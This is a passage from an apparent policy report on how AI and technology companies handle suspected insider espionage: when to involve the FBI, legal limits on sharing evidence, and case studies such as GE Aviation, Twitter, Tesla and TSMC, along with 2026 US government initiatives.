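The main reason to call early is that evidence outside the company may disappear while the company studies its own logs. FBI agents can seek a warrant for a private email account or check a supposed consultant's name against classified records. They may also be able to stop a suspect at the airport. Both Ding and Alfozan had booked one-way flights abroad, so a few days' delay could have let either of them leave the country.

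A company gives up some control when it calls the FBI. Agents may want an engineer suspected of stealing files to keep working for a month so that they can identify who is receiving the files. The company can refuse, since it still decides who works there, but refusing may ruin the investigation. It should therefore reduce the engineer's access before the first meeting with agents, if it can do so quietly, and ask the agents to agree on a date for reviewing any delay in removing the engineer.

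The company also cannot withdraw a criminal case, because prosecutors decide whether to bring or drop charges. They may decline to charge anyone even after the company has waited for months. If they do bring charges, the engineer's name and an outline of the theft normally become public. Judges can protect trade secrets during a trial, but the company still has to help prove that the information was secret and valuable. At the sentencing of Yanjun Xu, the Chinese intelligence officer who targeted GE Aviation, lawyers argued over GE's estimate that one engine cost $107 million to develop.

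The disruption can last for years. Agents may interview the suspect's colleagues, and defence lawyers can demand company records or call the company's engineers as witnesses. Chinese researchers may wonder whether the FBI is investigating them too, especially after the failures of the China Initiative. The company cannot call off the inquiry, even if the suspect is innocent.

The FBI's top cyber official, Bryan Vorndran, promised victims of computer attacks "Ritz Carlton-level customer service", including help with regulators and the media, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised by the NCJA, a criminal-justice association. That offer is less useful to a company that suspects it has a spy, because its biggest worries are its own staff and secrets.

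After one odd download, it is sensible for a company to wait to call the FBI while it rules out innocent explanations and builds a better case. But it should call within a day if there are signs that a foreign state is involved, if model weights may have left its systems, or if the suspect is about to travel. In those situations, the missing evidence is mostly in private accounts or foreign records, so the company is unlikely to find it by spending another week on its own logs.

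### What a company can hand over

A company can give the FBI most of its internal telemetry without a warrant or subpoena, because the company owns those records. Different rules apply to customers' data and employees' private property.

| Material | Can the company volunteer it? |
|---|---|
| Access logs, badge scans and camera footage | Generally yes |
| A company laptop and the work files on it | Generally yes, though messages to an employee's own lawyer need care |
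| Work email and chat | Generally yes, because the federal limits on disclosure cover services offered to the public |
| Personnel files | Mostly, but medical information and polygraph results have special rules |
| Notes of interviews by company lawyers | Yes, but usually at the cost of their legal privilege |
| Records about European staff | Only if data protection law allows it |
| Customers' chats and messages | Generally no without a warrant, unless an exception applies |
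| Customers' names, internet addresses and payment records | Generally no without legal process, unless an exception applies |
| An employee's own phone, home or bank records | No; agents need the employee's consent or legal process |

Some companies ask for a subpoena even when they could volunteer the records. A subpoena makes it harder for an employee or business partner to claim that the company broke a promise of confidentiality. But it takes time, and its wording may leave out records that agents don't know exist. A company can instead hand over its own logs at once and ask for legal process only for records it isn't sure it can share.

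The emergency exception for customer data covers disclosures to American authorities, but foreign police make emergency requests too. Saudi authorities sent Twitter emergency requests about at least 33 of the accounts that Ali Alzabarah, a Twitter engineer, allegedly looked up in secret for the Saudi government. Twitter granted some of the requests. A company that receives a cluster of official requests from one government should check whether any employee has been opening the same accounts.

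### The private-search rule

Prosecutors can generally use what a company finds by searching on its own initiative, even if FBI agents would have needed a warrant for the same search. The leading case is *United States v. Jacobsen*, which the Supreme Court decided in 1984. Federal Express staff had opened a damaged parcel to examine it for an insurance claim. They cut open a duct-tape tube inside and found plastic bags of white powder. They put the bags back in the tube and the tube in the box, then called federal drug agents.

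The first agent to arrive took out the bags and tested a little of the powder, which was cocaine. The Court's reasoning had three steps:

1. The Federal Express staff opened the parcel for their employer's purposes, so the Fourth Amendment did not apply to their search.
2. The agent could look again at what they had already seen, because the owners no longer had any privacy in it.
3. The test went further than the staff had gone, so it needed its own justification. The Court allowed it because it could reveal only whether the powder was cocaine, and nobody has a legitimate privacy interest in possessing cocaine.

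The third step matters most for computer files. Suppose an engineer leaves a personal USB drive in a meeting room. To find out whose it is, a security officer opens five of its 2,000 documents and sees chip designs. Agents can read the same five, but should get a warrant before reading the rest.

It may also matter whether a person or a program reviewed the material. In a 2021 case before the federal appeals court covering California, Google's software had matched four email attachments to known images of child abuse. An agent then opened them without a warrant, although nobody at Google had opened them. The court held that the agent's search went further than Google's. Some other appeals courts have taken a different view of automated matches, but an agent in San Francisco who received a chatbot conversation that only a filter had flagged would be wise to get a warrant before reading it.

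A company stops being a private searcher if it acts as an arm of the government. The federal appeals court that covers California considers whether officials knew about the search and went along with it, and whether the searcher meant to help them or to serve its own purposes. In 2022 it held that Yahoo had searched users' accounts as a private company when it investigated the sale of child abuse material. Yahoo had talked to federal agents, but it had its own business reasons for removing such material from its service.

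The same court had reached the opposite result in 1981, when it ruled on an airline employee who had opened someone's overnight case. The Drug Enforcement Administration had paid him for information before, and he hoped for another reward. The airline had no reason of its own to open the case. The court held that he had acted for the government, so prosecutors could not use the drugs he found.

An AI company that searches an engineer's desk for a missing prototype and then calls the FBI is acting on its own, as Yahoo was. If an agent then asks the security team to look in the engineer's rucksack, the team is probably acting for the government. It therefore matters who proposed the search of Alfozan's bag at OpenAI. If a judge decides that the government was responsible for an illegal search, prosecutors may be unable to use what the search found or any evidence it led to.

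The company can avoid much of this problem for property it owns. In a Montana case, staff at a payment-processing firm entered an employee's locked office and copied his work computer, apparently at an FBI agent's request. In 2007 the appeals court accepted that he had some privacy in the office, but it allowed the evidence because the firm could consent to a search of its own premises and computer. The firm could not have consented to a search of his personal phone.

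Interviews carry a similar risk. In 2019 a federal judge in New York found that the government had in effect outsourced its investigation of interest-rate manipulation to Deutsche Bank. The bank's lawyers had interviewed a trader, Gavin Black, who faced dismissal if he refused. Because the government was responsible for the interviews, the judge treated his answers as compelled, in breach of the Fifth Amendment. The judge let his conviction stand because prosecutors had not used the answers against him, though an appeals court later overturned it for other reasons.

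A company working with the FBI should therefore keep making its own decisions and record its reasons before each search or interview. If agents want more than the company has decided to do, the company can ask them to get a warrant or do the work themselves.

### GE Aviation and Yanjun Xu

In March 2017, a Chinese university used LinkedIn to invite David Zheng, a GE Aviation engineer, to give a talk. GE did not discover the invitation. Zheng replied that he could not share GE's confidential information, but he did not tell the company about the talk. Before he left for the talk, he copied five export-controlled training files to his personal computer without permission. Judge Davis described these events in *United States v. Yanjun Xu* (2024), the appeals court opinion upholding Xu's conviction.

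The FBI investigated the trip and interviewed Zheng in November 2017. He agreed to cooperate, and prosecutors agreed not to charge him. FBI agents then took over his correspondence with Xu, posing as Zheng.

In January 2018 Xu asked for details of how GE designed its engine fans. GE agreed to let the FBI send him a two-page GE document, according to the Justice Department's *Chinese Government Intelligence Officer Sentenced to 20 Years in Prison*. The document carried a warning about disclosing proprietary information, which made it harder for Xu to claim later that he had thought the material was public.

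The FBI also needed Xu to leave China, where it could not arrest him. Zheng told Xu that he could not visit because GE was sending him to Europe that spring. Xu offered to meet him there. He asked Zheng to copy the files on his work computer onto a portable drive and then bring the computer with him. He said the earlier files had contained "pretty good stuff". Zheng insisted that they meet in Belgium.

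Belgian police arrested Xu and a second intelligence officer on April 1, 2018. Xu was carrying $7,000 in cash and several blank memory cards. The police seized four phones, but someone wiped one remotely before agents could copy it. The other phones contained messages and documents about his work for the Ministry of State Security and evidence of his interest in other aviation companies, which GE could not have obtained from its own logs.

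Xu was the first Chinese intelligence officer extradited to the United States for trial. In 2022 a judge sentenced him to 20 years in prison. The United States released him in November 2024 in a prisoner exchange that freed three Americans held in China. The government valued the exchange more than the rest of his sentence, and GE had no say in that choice.

### Twitter and Ali Alzabarah

Ali Alzabarah, a Saudi citizen, helped keep Twitter's website running. His job did not require him to see users' private details, but he had access to an internal tool that displayed them. From May to November 2015 he looked up more than 6,000 users, including prominent critics of the Saudi government. FBI agent Letitia Wu gave that count in *Criminal Complaint*, her sworn statement for the charges filed in 2019. Alzabarah has not stood trial.

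Twitter does not appear to have noticed until the government warned it. *Blood and Oil* (Hope and Scheck, 2020) reports that American intelligence agencies picked up the employee's contacts with a Saudi official and told the FBI. An agent then told Twitter's lawyers about him and asked them not to alert him. The lawyers reportedly distrusted law enforcement and confronted him the following afternoon. Twitter declined to comment for the book, and this account of the FBI's request rests on journalism, not court records.

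According to court records, Twitter questioned Alzabarah on December 2, 2015, and he said he had looked at the accounts out of curiosity. The company suspended him, took his laptop and escorted him out at about 4:29 p.m. That evening he called an associate, who drove him around while they tried to reach the Saudi official and the Saudi consul general in Los Angeles. Courthouse News' *Defense calls feds' case against accused Saudi spy full of holes* describes grand jury testimony in which the associate recalled Alzabarah telling the official, "I think they know and I need to leave."

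FBI agents were watching him that night. At about 7 a.m. on December 3, he boarded a flight to Los Angeles with his wife and daughter. He waited there for more than six hours and then flew to Saudi Arabia. He resigned by email from the plane, then worked for the same official on a team that monitored and manipulated social media.

Twitter probably caused the employee's sudden departure by confronting him, but the FBI had more than 22 hours to stop him after he left the office. Agents needed probable cause to arrest him, though, and the investigation was reportedly at an early stage. An agency that warns a company about an employee should therefore be prepared for the company to act immediately.

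Twitter had good reason to act, because the Saudi government jailed and tortured critics and each extra day of access could have put users in danger. But the company could have protected users without singling him out by removing the tool from everyone whose job did not require it. Twitter did tighten access to the tool after December 2015, according to Wu.

The case also shows the limits of a company's logs. Twitter's own inquiry found no evidence that he had given data to the Saudis, according to Engadget (2018). The logs showed only what he had opened. On June 6, 2015, for example, he looked up four accounts around midday. The FBI later got a court's permission to search the Saudi official's email and found a note about the same four users, saved that afternoon. It included one user's internet address and last login time.

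Twitter told almost none of its staff about the Alzabarah case. A former executive told BuzzFeed News that the company's top lawyer had told him never to discuss it. Some secrecy was reasonable while the FBI was investigating. But another former employee said that nobody had warned the team dealing with foreign governments that it might face such approaches, and Twitter could have briefed the team about them without mentioning Alzabarah.

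The FBI later had to move quickly against his former colleague Ahmad Abouammo because agents learned in October 2018 that the New York Times was about to reveal the investigation. They flew to Seattle, and when they questioned him at home, he went upstairs and forged an invoice for money he had received from the Saudi official, according to FindLaw's *United States of America v. Ahmad Abouammo*. A jury convicted him in 2022 of crimes including acting as a Saudi agent. But the Supreme Court ruled unanimously in June 2026 that prosecutors should have brought the invoice charge in Seattle, not California, as Bloomberg Government's *Supreme Court Sides With Convicted Saudi Spy in Venue Fight* (2026) reported.

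### The attempted bribe at Tesla

In July 2020 a Russian named Egor Kriuchkov sent a WhatsApp message to an employee of Tesla's factory in Nevada whom he had met years earlier. Two weeks later he flew to California and drove to Nevada. He socialised with the employee for several days, according to Fortune (2020), and then asked the employee to install malware so that his group could steal Tesla's data and demand about $4 million for it. He first offered the employee $500,000, then $1 million.

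The employee told Tesla, and the FBI learned of the offer soon afterwards, SecurityWeek reported. He kept meeting Kriuchkov, once in the rental car, and recorded their conversations in places where agents could not easily watch. Agents arrested Kriuchkov in Los Angeles on August 22. He pleaded guilty to conspiring to damage a computer, was sentenced to the roughly ten months he had already served, and was then deported. Prosecutors did not allege that the Russian state was involved.

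The employee was a Russian speaker and not an American citizen, so a company that kept such people away from its networks would have lost the person who protected it. His recordings were legally safer because he made them under FBI direction. Tesla would have taken a much greater risk by running the same meetings alone.

### Why the three cases ended differently

| | GE Aviation | Twitter | Tesla |
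|---|---|---|---|
| How it came to light | The FBI investigated an engineer's trip to China | American agencies reportedly picked up the engineer's contacts | An employee reported a bribe |
| What the company contributed | A document to send to Xu, and its silence | Logs and a seized laptop | A quick report, and its silence |
| What the FBI contributed | A cooperating engineer, a false correspondence and help from Belgium | The warning, surveillance and searches of private accounts | Direction of the meetings, surveillance and an arrest |
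| Result | Arrested the intelligence officer | The suspected spy escaped | Arrested the man offering the bribe |

GE and Tesla helped the FBI keep its target unaware, while Twitter alerted Alzabarah that he was in trouble by interviewing him. But Twitter's problem was also harder, because Alzabarah was himself the suspect and still had access to people's private data. In the other two cases, Zheng and the Tesla employee were cooperating with agents, who could control what the other side learned.

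The FBI had months to plan the Belgian meeting and weeks to record Kriuchkov. If Hope and Scheck are right, it had about a day between warning Twitter and losing control of the case. The FBI and Twitter could have used their first meeting to agree on how to protect users, when to confront Alzabarah and what agents needed before he could leave the country.

### Taiwan and Britain

Taiwan treats its most advanced chip technology as a matter of national security, even when the suspected buyer is a company in a friendly country. In 2025 TSMC, the world's largest contract chipmaker, noticed unauthorised activity during routine monitoring. It suspected that staff had leaked details of its newest chipmaking process, known as 2-nanometre, and referred the matter to prosecutors.

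Prosecutors arrested six people, according to Fortune (2025). One had worked for Tokyo Electron, a Japanese chip-equipment maker that supplies TSMC. Prosecutors alleged that he had left TSMC for Tokyo Electron and asked former colleagues for confidential information to help his new employer win more of TSMC's business. Tuoi Tre News' *Taiwan court hands out jail terms of up to 10 years* (2026) reported that prosecutors filed the first charges in August under laws including the National Security Act.

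In April 2026 a court sentenced the former Tokyo Electron employee to ten years in prison and four other people to up to six years. It also fined Tokyo Electron's local unit about $4.8 million, according to WOKV's *Taiwan court sentences ex-Tokyo Electron staff to 10 years*. TSMC's referral led to these heavy penalties within nine months of the first arrests, but it also led to a public case against one of TSMC's own suppliers.

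Taiwan's government keeps a list of core technologies, including advanced chipmaking, and its National Security Act sets special penalties for stealing them. TSMC did not need to show that a foreign intelligence service was involved. American prosecutors can also charge ordinary trade-secret theft without showing that a foreign state was involved, but the United States has no equivalent list that would give stolen model weights the same status.

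In Britain, a company can take advice from the National Protective Security Authority, which is part of MI5. Its guidance for technology firms recommends putting a board member in charge of security, identifying the most valuable assets and planning for incidents. Stealing a trade secret for a foreign power can bring up to 14 years in prison under the National Security Act 2023. MI5 investigates foreign spies but cannot arrest them, so it works with the police. A London AI lab may therefore deal with MI5 about the threat and the police about the evidence, and report any computer break-in to the National Cyber Security Centre.

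## Getting intelligence from government and from other companies

Twitter's logs could not show that Alzabarah was in touch with a Saudi official, but American intelligence agencies reportedly knew. A tip from them can also reduce the number of innocent people a company has to investigate. But most of what the agencies know is classified. Other AI companies may have encountered the same fake recruiters, but they have legal reasons to be careful about what they share.

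### Why a classified warning is hard to use

Suppose a source inside a foreign intelligence service tells an American agency that the service is paying an engineer at an AI company. Officials can normally give that report only to someone who has a security clearance and needs the information. A company that sells mostly to the public may have two or three such people, or none. Hiring former intelligence officers doesn't solve this unless an agency has sponsored them again, because their access ended when they left government.

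To store classified documents in its own offices, the company also needs a facility clearance, which it can apply for only if an agency or a contractor with classified work sponsors it. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency then examines the company's owners and foreign investors, and its most senior manager needs a clearance too. The most sensitive intelligence has to stay in specially built rooms where phones are banned. A company without such a room can send its security chief to read a report at an FBI office, but the chief may have to leave any notes there.

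The security chief now knows the engineer's name but cannot explain the problem to the engineer's manager or to human resources unless they have clearances too. Disclosing the report to them could be a crime and could also expose the source. If the company fires the engineer the next morning, the foreign intelligence service will ask who knew about the payments, and perhaps only five people did. An agency may therefore tell the company not to act without its permission.

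Dismissing an engineer because of a classified report can cause trouble in court even if the dismissal was justified. If the engineer sues for discrimination, the company has to offer a lawful reason and support it, but it cannot produce the report. If it claims poor performance instead, the engineer's good reviews will make that reason look like a pretext for discrimination. Only the government can assert the state secrets privilege, which keeps evidence out of court and sometimes ends the case, and a company has no right to make it do so.

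If a government agency warns a company about an engineer, the company can, with the agency's agreement, check its own logs and act on what it finds. If the engineer downloaded files they had no reason to open, a manager can discuss that openly. That evidence has to be strong enough by itself, because the engineer's lawyer will ask why investigators chose those logs. If the logs show nothing, the company can still tighten access for the engineer's whole team.

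### Briefings, summaries and cleared staff

In a defensive briefing, officials can leave out the intelligence behind their warning. Some briefings are general, such as a talk on how Chinese intelligence uses LinkedIn, while others name one of the recipient's contacts. In about 2015, the FBI warned Eric Swalwell, a California congressman, about Christine Fang, a suspected Chinese intelligence operative who had helped raise money for his campaign. Axios reported in 2020 that he cut off contact with her and that officials did not accuse him of wrongdoing.

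A specific briefing can also alert the wrong person. In 2016, the FBI considered warning Donald Trump's presidential campaign about Russian interference. The Justice Department's inspector general later found that the FBI decided against it because anyone on the campaign who was working with Russia might have changed tactics or hidden evidence. An agency faces the same problem at an AI company if it doesn't know which employee a foreign intelligence service has recruited.

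American intelligence agencies have a formal duty to warn people whom someone plans to kill, kidnap or seriously injure. They have no equivalent duty to warn targets of espionage, so officials decide case by case whether a warning is worth the risk to their investigation. Officials have not explained why Jensen Huang, by his account, received no warning about Alice Huang. They may have wanted to protect their reported surveillance of her. Nvidia could not argue for a warning because it did not know that officials were deciding whether to give one.

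Agencies can also write a summary that is unclassified or has a lower classification than the full report. Officials call this a tear-line, because it traditionally sat below a line where the reader could tear the page. The full report might identify the source and the foreign officer, while the summary gives only the name and web domain of a fake consultancy. That is enough for a company to search its work email for messages from the consultancy. But the agency that produced the intelligence normally has to approve the summary, which takes time, and the agency may remove so much detail that the company learns only that foreign spies are interested in AI researchers.

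In an emergency, officials can grant temporary access to classified information. When hackers repeatedly disrupted American banks' websites in 2012 and 2013, the FBI gave scores of bank executives one-day clearances and briefed them by video in its field offices. This works for a threat that many companies face together, but it is less suited to a year-long spy case in which the company will have new questions every month.

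To receive classified warnings, a company needs a few permanent liaison staff with clearances, including a lawyer and someone who can change an employee's access without explaining why. One board member should also have a clearance, in case a warning concerns the chief executive. The liaison staff will usually learn more by asking narrow questions. An agency may refuse to reveal everything it knows about the company's employees but let the company search for one domain.

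### What the June 2026 memorandum offers

On June 5, 2026, President Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). Government Executive's *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI* (2026) explained that the memorandum's main aim is to get advanced AI into military and intelligence work sooner. Section 4(c), which deals with protecting the companies that make advanced AI, gave the secretaries of defence and energy, the Director of National Intelligence and the NSA director 120 days to develop partnerships with "willing private-sector companies" through the NSA's AI Security Center.

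The partnerships may include:

- sharing threat intelligence
- joint exercises in which testers attack AI systems to find their weaknesses
- help with vetting staff
- security research that companies cannot do alone
- better physical and computer security for data centres
- technical support like that which defence contractors receive.

Companies can decline the partnerships, and the word "may" in the memorandum lets agencies choose which kinds of help to offer. Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI* compares the partnerships to another voluntary scheme, an AI cybersecurity clearinghouse proposed in an executive order three days earlier. The help also depends on funding from Congress, and a company that receives no help cannot sue.

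Section 4(c) does not name the FBI, although Trump addressed the memorandum to the FBI director, among others. A company could therefore have a good relationship with the NSA and still have to start again with the FBI when it suspects an engineer. The agencies must coordinate their dealings with companies only "when practicable".

The technical support is the easiest part to deliver. The NSA already gives defence contractors free services, such as blocking connections to known malicious websites and looking for weaknesses visible from the internet. These help against hackers, but they won't reveal that a researcher is meeting a foreign intelligence officer.

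Vetting is more relevant to that researcher, but the memorandum does not define it. An agency might only advise a company on interview questions, or it might search classified records for the 12 people who can copy model weights. If the agency replied only "we would not give this person access", the company would again have a warning it could not explain. Title VII's national-security exception would probably not protect a company that acted on the reply, because section 4(c) sets no requirement that employees must meet. The Privacy Act of 1974 also restricts what agencies can disclose about citizens and permanent residents, so an agency might first need each employee's written consent.

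### What followed the deadline

The 120 days ended on October 3, 2026. By early December, no agency appeared to have published a list of partner companies or said how many employees it had helped to vet. Some of this work may be classified, so the lack of announcements doesn't prove that the agencies missed the deadline.

*NSA is teaming up with AI companies to tackle foreign spying threats* (DiMolfetta, 2026) gave the clearest public sign of progress on December 8. The NSA runs the centre that section 4(c) put in charge, so the memorandum may have prompted the effort. The agency did not say whether it had also asked American AI firms to pause or narrow their research on cryptography, as other reports that week had claimed. If it had, companies would be taking security advice from an agency that also wanted to influence their research. They should therefore settle in advance what each meeting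 is for and how the NSA may use what they reveal.

The day after the deadline, Trump created a task force on AI policy, the Super Intelligence Force, and put Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, in charge. Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) lists three other members: the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon's chief technology officer and the head of the government's personnel office. The group reports to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles.

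One of the White House AI task force's jobs is to carry out a voluntary accord with six leading AI developers, according to *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (Daws, 2026). Clayton may let the industry set up its own body to write safety and security standards. That could help counterintelligence teams if the body agreed on, for example, how many people should be able to copy a model's weights. But *The national intelligence chief steering AI* (Gold, 2026) reported that in its first weeks the task force concentrated on using existing law to make AI companies behave responsibly. The task force gives the largest companies a route to the official who oversees all the intelligence agencies, but there is little public evidence that it has warned them about spies.

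The Justice Department formed its own task force in November. It coordinates criminal and civil cases involving AI and is the department's main link to Clayton's group, according to *Justice Department creates new task force to police AI misuse* (Dille, 2026). On December 3, the Department of Justice (2026) announced guidance that prosecutors will use to judge whether companies that develop or use advanced AI have adequate compliance programmes.

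A company that asks the government for help may be giving evidence to people who could prosecute it. For example, a report that an engineer showed controlled chip designs to a visitor from China may also reveal that the company broke export rules. Before sending a report, the company's lawyer should ask who will receive it. The company still has good reason to report a theft, because prosecutors are generally more lenient with companies that come forward than with those they catch.

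### The end of the technology-theft strike force

The government has also closed the Disruptive Technology Strike Force, which specialised in these cases. The Justice and Commerce departments created it in early 2023 to stop hostile states from acquiring advanced American technology. It brought together prosecutors, FBI agents and export-control investigators in about a dozen metropolitan areas, including San Jose in Silicon Valley. By the end of 2024 it had filed charges in 25 criminal cases, including the one against Linwei Ding.

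The Trump administration later disbanded it, according to six people cited in a New York Times report that IANS summarised. In the reply IANS quoted, a White House official did not confirm this but said the administration had taken enforcement and counterintelligence actions to protect American technology.

Closing the strike force left the laws in place, and prosecutors still won their case against Ding. The loss to companies is harder to measure, but they can no longer count on finding one local team to handle a theft of chip designs, which can involve trade-secret law, export controls and a foreign intelligence service at once. The new Justice Department task force is meant to guard against foreign states' misuse of AI, among other threats, but it also polices the companies themselves.

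The administration had already cut back related work. In 2025, Attorney General Pam Bondi disbanded the FBI's Foreign Influence Task Force and gave lower priority to prosecuting undeclared foreign agents, according to Jenner & Block's *Bondi DOJ Pivots on Approach to National Security Enforcement*. She still allowed criminal charges for conduct resembling traditional espionage. That should still cover a foreign officer who recruits an engineer, but it might not cover a consultant who quietly lobbies for a foreign government.

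### Sharing through the Frontier Model Forum

Companies can also learn from one another. On April 6, 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google's parent company, Alphabet, announced plans to use the Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit they founded with Microsoft in 2023, to share information about Chinese-linked industrial espionage. The plan targets distillation, or copying a model through its outputs, according to *The American AI Sector Bands Together To Stop Chinese Theft* (2026), a brief from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies.

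All three companies believe that Chinese developers have copied their models in this way. OpenAI and Microsoft accused the Chinese company DeepSeek of doing so in early 2025, and Anthropic accused three Chinese firms in February 2026. The White House said in April that such campaigns used tens of thousands of proxy accounts, which hide who is asking the questions.

Sharing intelligence helps because an operator blocked by one company can move to another the same afternoon. Suppose Anthropic closes 3,000 accounts and finds that they used the same reseller and sent near-identical prompts. If it passes on the reseller's name and the prompt pattern, OpenAI can look for similar accounts before the operator has collected much, even without knowing who was behind the accounts Anthropic closed.

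Antitrust law limits what AI companies can share with each other. In 2014, the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission said that sharing cybersecurity information was unlikely to violate it, except when the information reveals business plans or affects prices. FDD argues that this exception has made AI companies cautious. Data on distillation can show how many queries a large customer makes and what it pays, which rivals could use to set their own prices. Companies could lower the risk by leaving out prices and sales volumes and having a lawyer review what they send.

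If the Stored Communications Act covers chatbots, it generally stops a provider from giving the contents of a customer's chats to a competitor. The Act is less strict about other account records, such as IP addresses, which a provider can share with another company more freely than with the government. The provider must still follow its own privacy policy and state privacy laws.

### Why a name is harder to share than a web address

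The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 lets companies share technical warnings called "cyber threat indicators", such as a malicious web address or a description of how an attacker gets past a security control. They must first remove personal information they know is unrelated to the threat. In return, the Act protects them from many lawsuits and from antitrust liability, though it does not permit them to exchange prices or customer lists. Federal agencies can use the indicators they receive to investigate espionage and trade-secret theft.

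The Act covers threats to computer systems and the information on them, which would include a fake recruiter's phishing email but not a suspicious lunch meeting. Its coverage of distillation is less clear, because it excludes conduct that only violates a consumer service's terms. It should cover a distillation campaign that uses stolen passwords, but might not cover one that uses ordinary paid accounts. FDD wants Congress to amend the Act to expressly cover AI companies that share information with each other and the government.

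Companies also cannot assume that the Act is in force. Congress let it lapse at the end of September 2025, revived it that November, and then extended it only to September 30, 2026. After that date, a company's lawyer needs to confirm that a later extension applies before the company relies on the Act's protection.

Sharing a suspicion about an employee is much riskier than sharing a web address. A company that tells a rival that a named engineer is a spy is accusing that person of a serious crime, and the engineer can sue for defamation if the accusation is false. American law often protects honest warnings between people with a common interest in the subject. The company loses that protection if it acted with malice, which can include making the accusation without reasonable grounds, and one odd download would be weak grounds.

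California also has rules against blacklisting, which make it a crime to use a misrepresentation to stop a former employee from getting another job and let the employee sue for three times the damages. A company can truthfully explain why someone left if a new employer asks, but a court can treat volunteering the information as initial evidence of an offence.

A shared list of suspects would also create legal problems. The Fair Credit Reporting Act covers organisations that regularly collect information about people for employers, even non-profits. If the Frontier Model Forum kept such a list for its members to use in hiring, it would probably have to follow the same rules as a background-check firm, and following them could alert a suspect. If most of the names were Chinese, every member could also face discrimination claims.

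| Information | What another company could do with it | Main risk in sharing it |
|---|---|---|
| Web domain of a fake consultancy | Search its own email | The consultancy may be genuine |
| Pattern of accounts used for distillation | Find and close similar accounts | Revealing customer data or prices |
| Description of an approach, without the employee's name | Brief its own staff | Colleagues may recognise the employee |
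| Name used by a supposed recruiter | Check messages and visitor records | The name may belong to an innocent person |
| Name of a suspected employee | Reject or watch that person | Defamation, blacklisting and discrimination |

The company can give an employee's name to the FBI instead. A good-faith report to the authorities has stronger protection against a defamation claim. But a rival may hire the employee while the FBI is still investigating, and the company will usually have to let that happen.

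### Proposals for closer ties

David Feith of the Hudson Institute, a conservative think tank, wants the government to identify vulnerable companies before they approach it. His 2026 testimony to the House Intelligence Committee, *A New Counterintelligence Map for the AI Age*, describes a "counterintelligence threshold", which a start-up crosses when its technology becomes important enough for a foreign intelligence service to want. He argues that the government has no systematic way to notice this and often learns of a company only when it wins a defence contract or suffers a break-in.

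Feith proposes a graduated partnership. The government would offer a company that crosses the threshold a named counterintelligence contact, threat intelligence, a voluntary security assessment and advice on insiders and foreign investors. The company would take on stronger duties only if it received classified information, sensitive contracts or other government access. For the leading AI companies, he wants a firmer agreement in which the government supplies classified intelligence and helps with vetting and investigations. These companies would have to meet serious standards for monitoring, privileged access and incident response.

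Offering a named contact requires few resources and would have helped the companies that, as Carlin found, had never thought about insider threats. The threshold is harder because officials would have to study private companies closely enough to judge which ones matter, perhaps before those companies want the attention. A list of those companies would also show a foreign intelligence service where to look.

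Civil-liberties groups already distrust the government's plans in this area. In *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), the Electronic Privacy Information Center says the June memorandum pays "lip service" to constitutional rights. Clayton's AI role adds to the concern because it puts the head of the intelligence agencies in charge of broad domestic technology policy (DiMolfetta, *US spy chief tapped as White House AI czar*, 2026). Feith says security must protect civil liberties and openness, but his testimony doesn't explain how someone could challenge a secret vetting result. A reasonable safeguard would limit government checks to the few people who can copy model weights or change security controls, and let an independent reviewer with a clearance hear their appeals.

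Companies may also come to depend on a government that can withdraw its help. The Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company sought assurances that its Claude models would not be used for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026). An appeals court upheld the label in September by two votes to one. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) says the majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. In August, a California court had found that a parallel label was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech.

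That dispute appears to have shaped the June memorandum. Under Section 3(b), agencies must end contracts, as far as the law allows, with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies. The Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* notes that many see this as a response to the Pentagon's legal battle. Agencies can grant exceptions of up to a year, including for sharing threat intelligence, so an agency could keep warning a company about spies after ending their other contracts.

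Even so, the Pentagon is one of the departments that section 4(c) put in charge of partnerships. Anthropic would have good reason to hesitate to show its staff records to a department that calls it a security risk, and Pentagon officials might hesitate to give secrets to a company that is suing them. Keeping counterintelligence help separate from contract disputes and routing that help through the FBI would each reduce the mistrust, though the FBI answers to the same president.

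*Ramping Up Corporate Counterintelligence* (Deeks and Eichensehr, 2026) calls for Congress to investigate other companies at risk of espionage after the Nvidia scandal and push them to improve their defences. Congress can compel testimony, so it could reach executives who ignore a voluntary offer. But a public hearing can show spies where a company is weak, and the Banks–Grassley letters show that lawmakers may press companies on nationality rules they cannot lawfully adopt. Committees could avoid some of these problems by questioning security chiefs in private and publishing only general findings.

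The Senate's pending intelligence bill for 2027 would create a counterintelligence office at the Commerce Department. The office could help with cases like Megaspeed, where an export-control inquiry and an alleged intelligence operation involved the same person. It would also give companies another agency to deal with and might make them warier of reporting a suspected spy to Commerce, since Commerce can restrict their exports.

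Small firms would gain the most from a shared centre that doesn't require clearances. In July 2025, the administration proposed an AI Information Sharing and Analysis Center, through which companies could exchange warnings with each other and the government. Banks have had a similar body since 1999. But in February 2026 a federal cybersecurity official said there was no timeline for setting up the AI centre. FDD wants the government to move faster. Privacy groups opposed the 2015 Act partly because they feared companies would send their customers' data to the government. An AI centre would face the same objection unless it removed that data first.

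Without such a centre, the largest companies will keep most of the advantages. They can hire former FBI officials to run their security, and six of them have an accord with the White House. A start-up with 30 employees and one valuable chip design may have nobody with a clearance and no lawyer who has contacted the FBI. An unclassified warning that names a fake consultancy is more useful to that company than a classified report, which it cannot read.

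## Where the capability gap lies

Given what each can see, companies should be more likely to catch copying and physical acts, and governments to catch the relationship with a foreign service. Most known cases fit this pattern, including two at Apple.

### Apple's two car-project cases

Apple spent years trying to build a self-driving car, and within nine months it caught two engineers taking secrets from the project.

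Xiaolang Zhang designed circuit boards for Apple's car. On April 30, 2018, after paternity leave and a trip to China, he told his supervisor that he was resigning to live near his sick mother. Later in the meeting, he said he planned to join Xpeng, a Chinese electric carmaker. The supervisor found him evasive and called in a security officer. Apple immediately took back his laptop and two phones and cut off his access, according to FBI agent Eric Proudfoot's 2018 affidavit.

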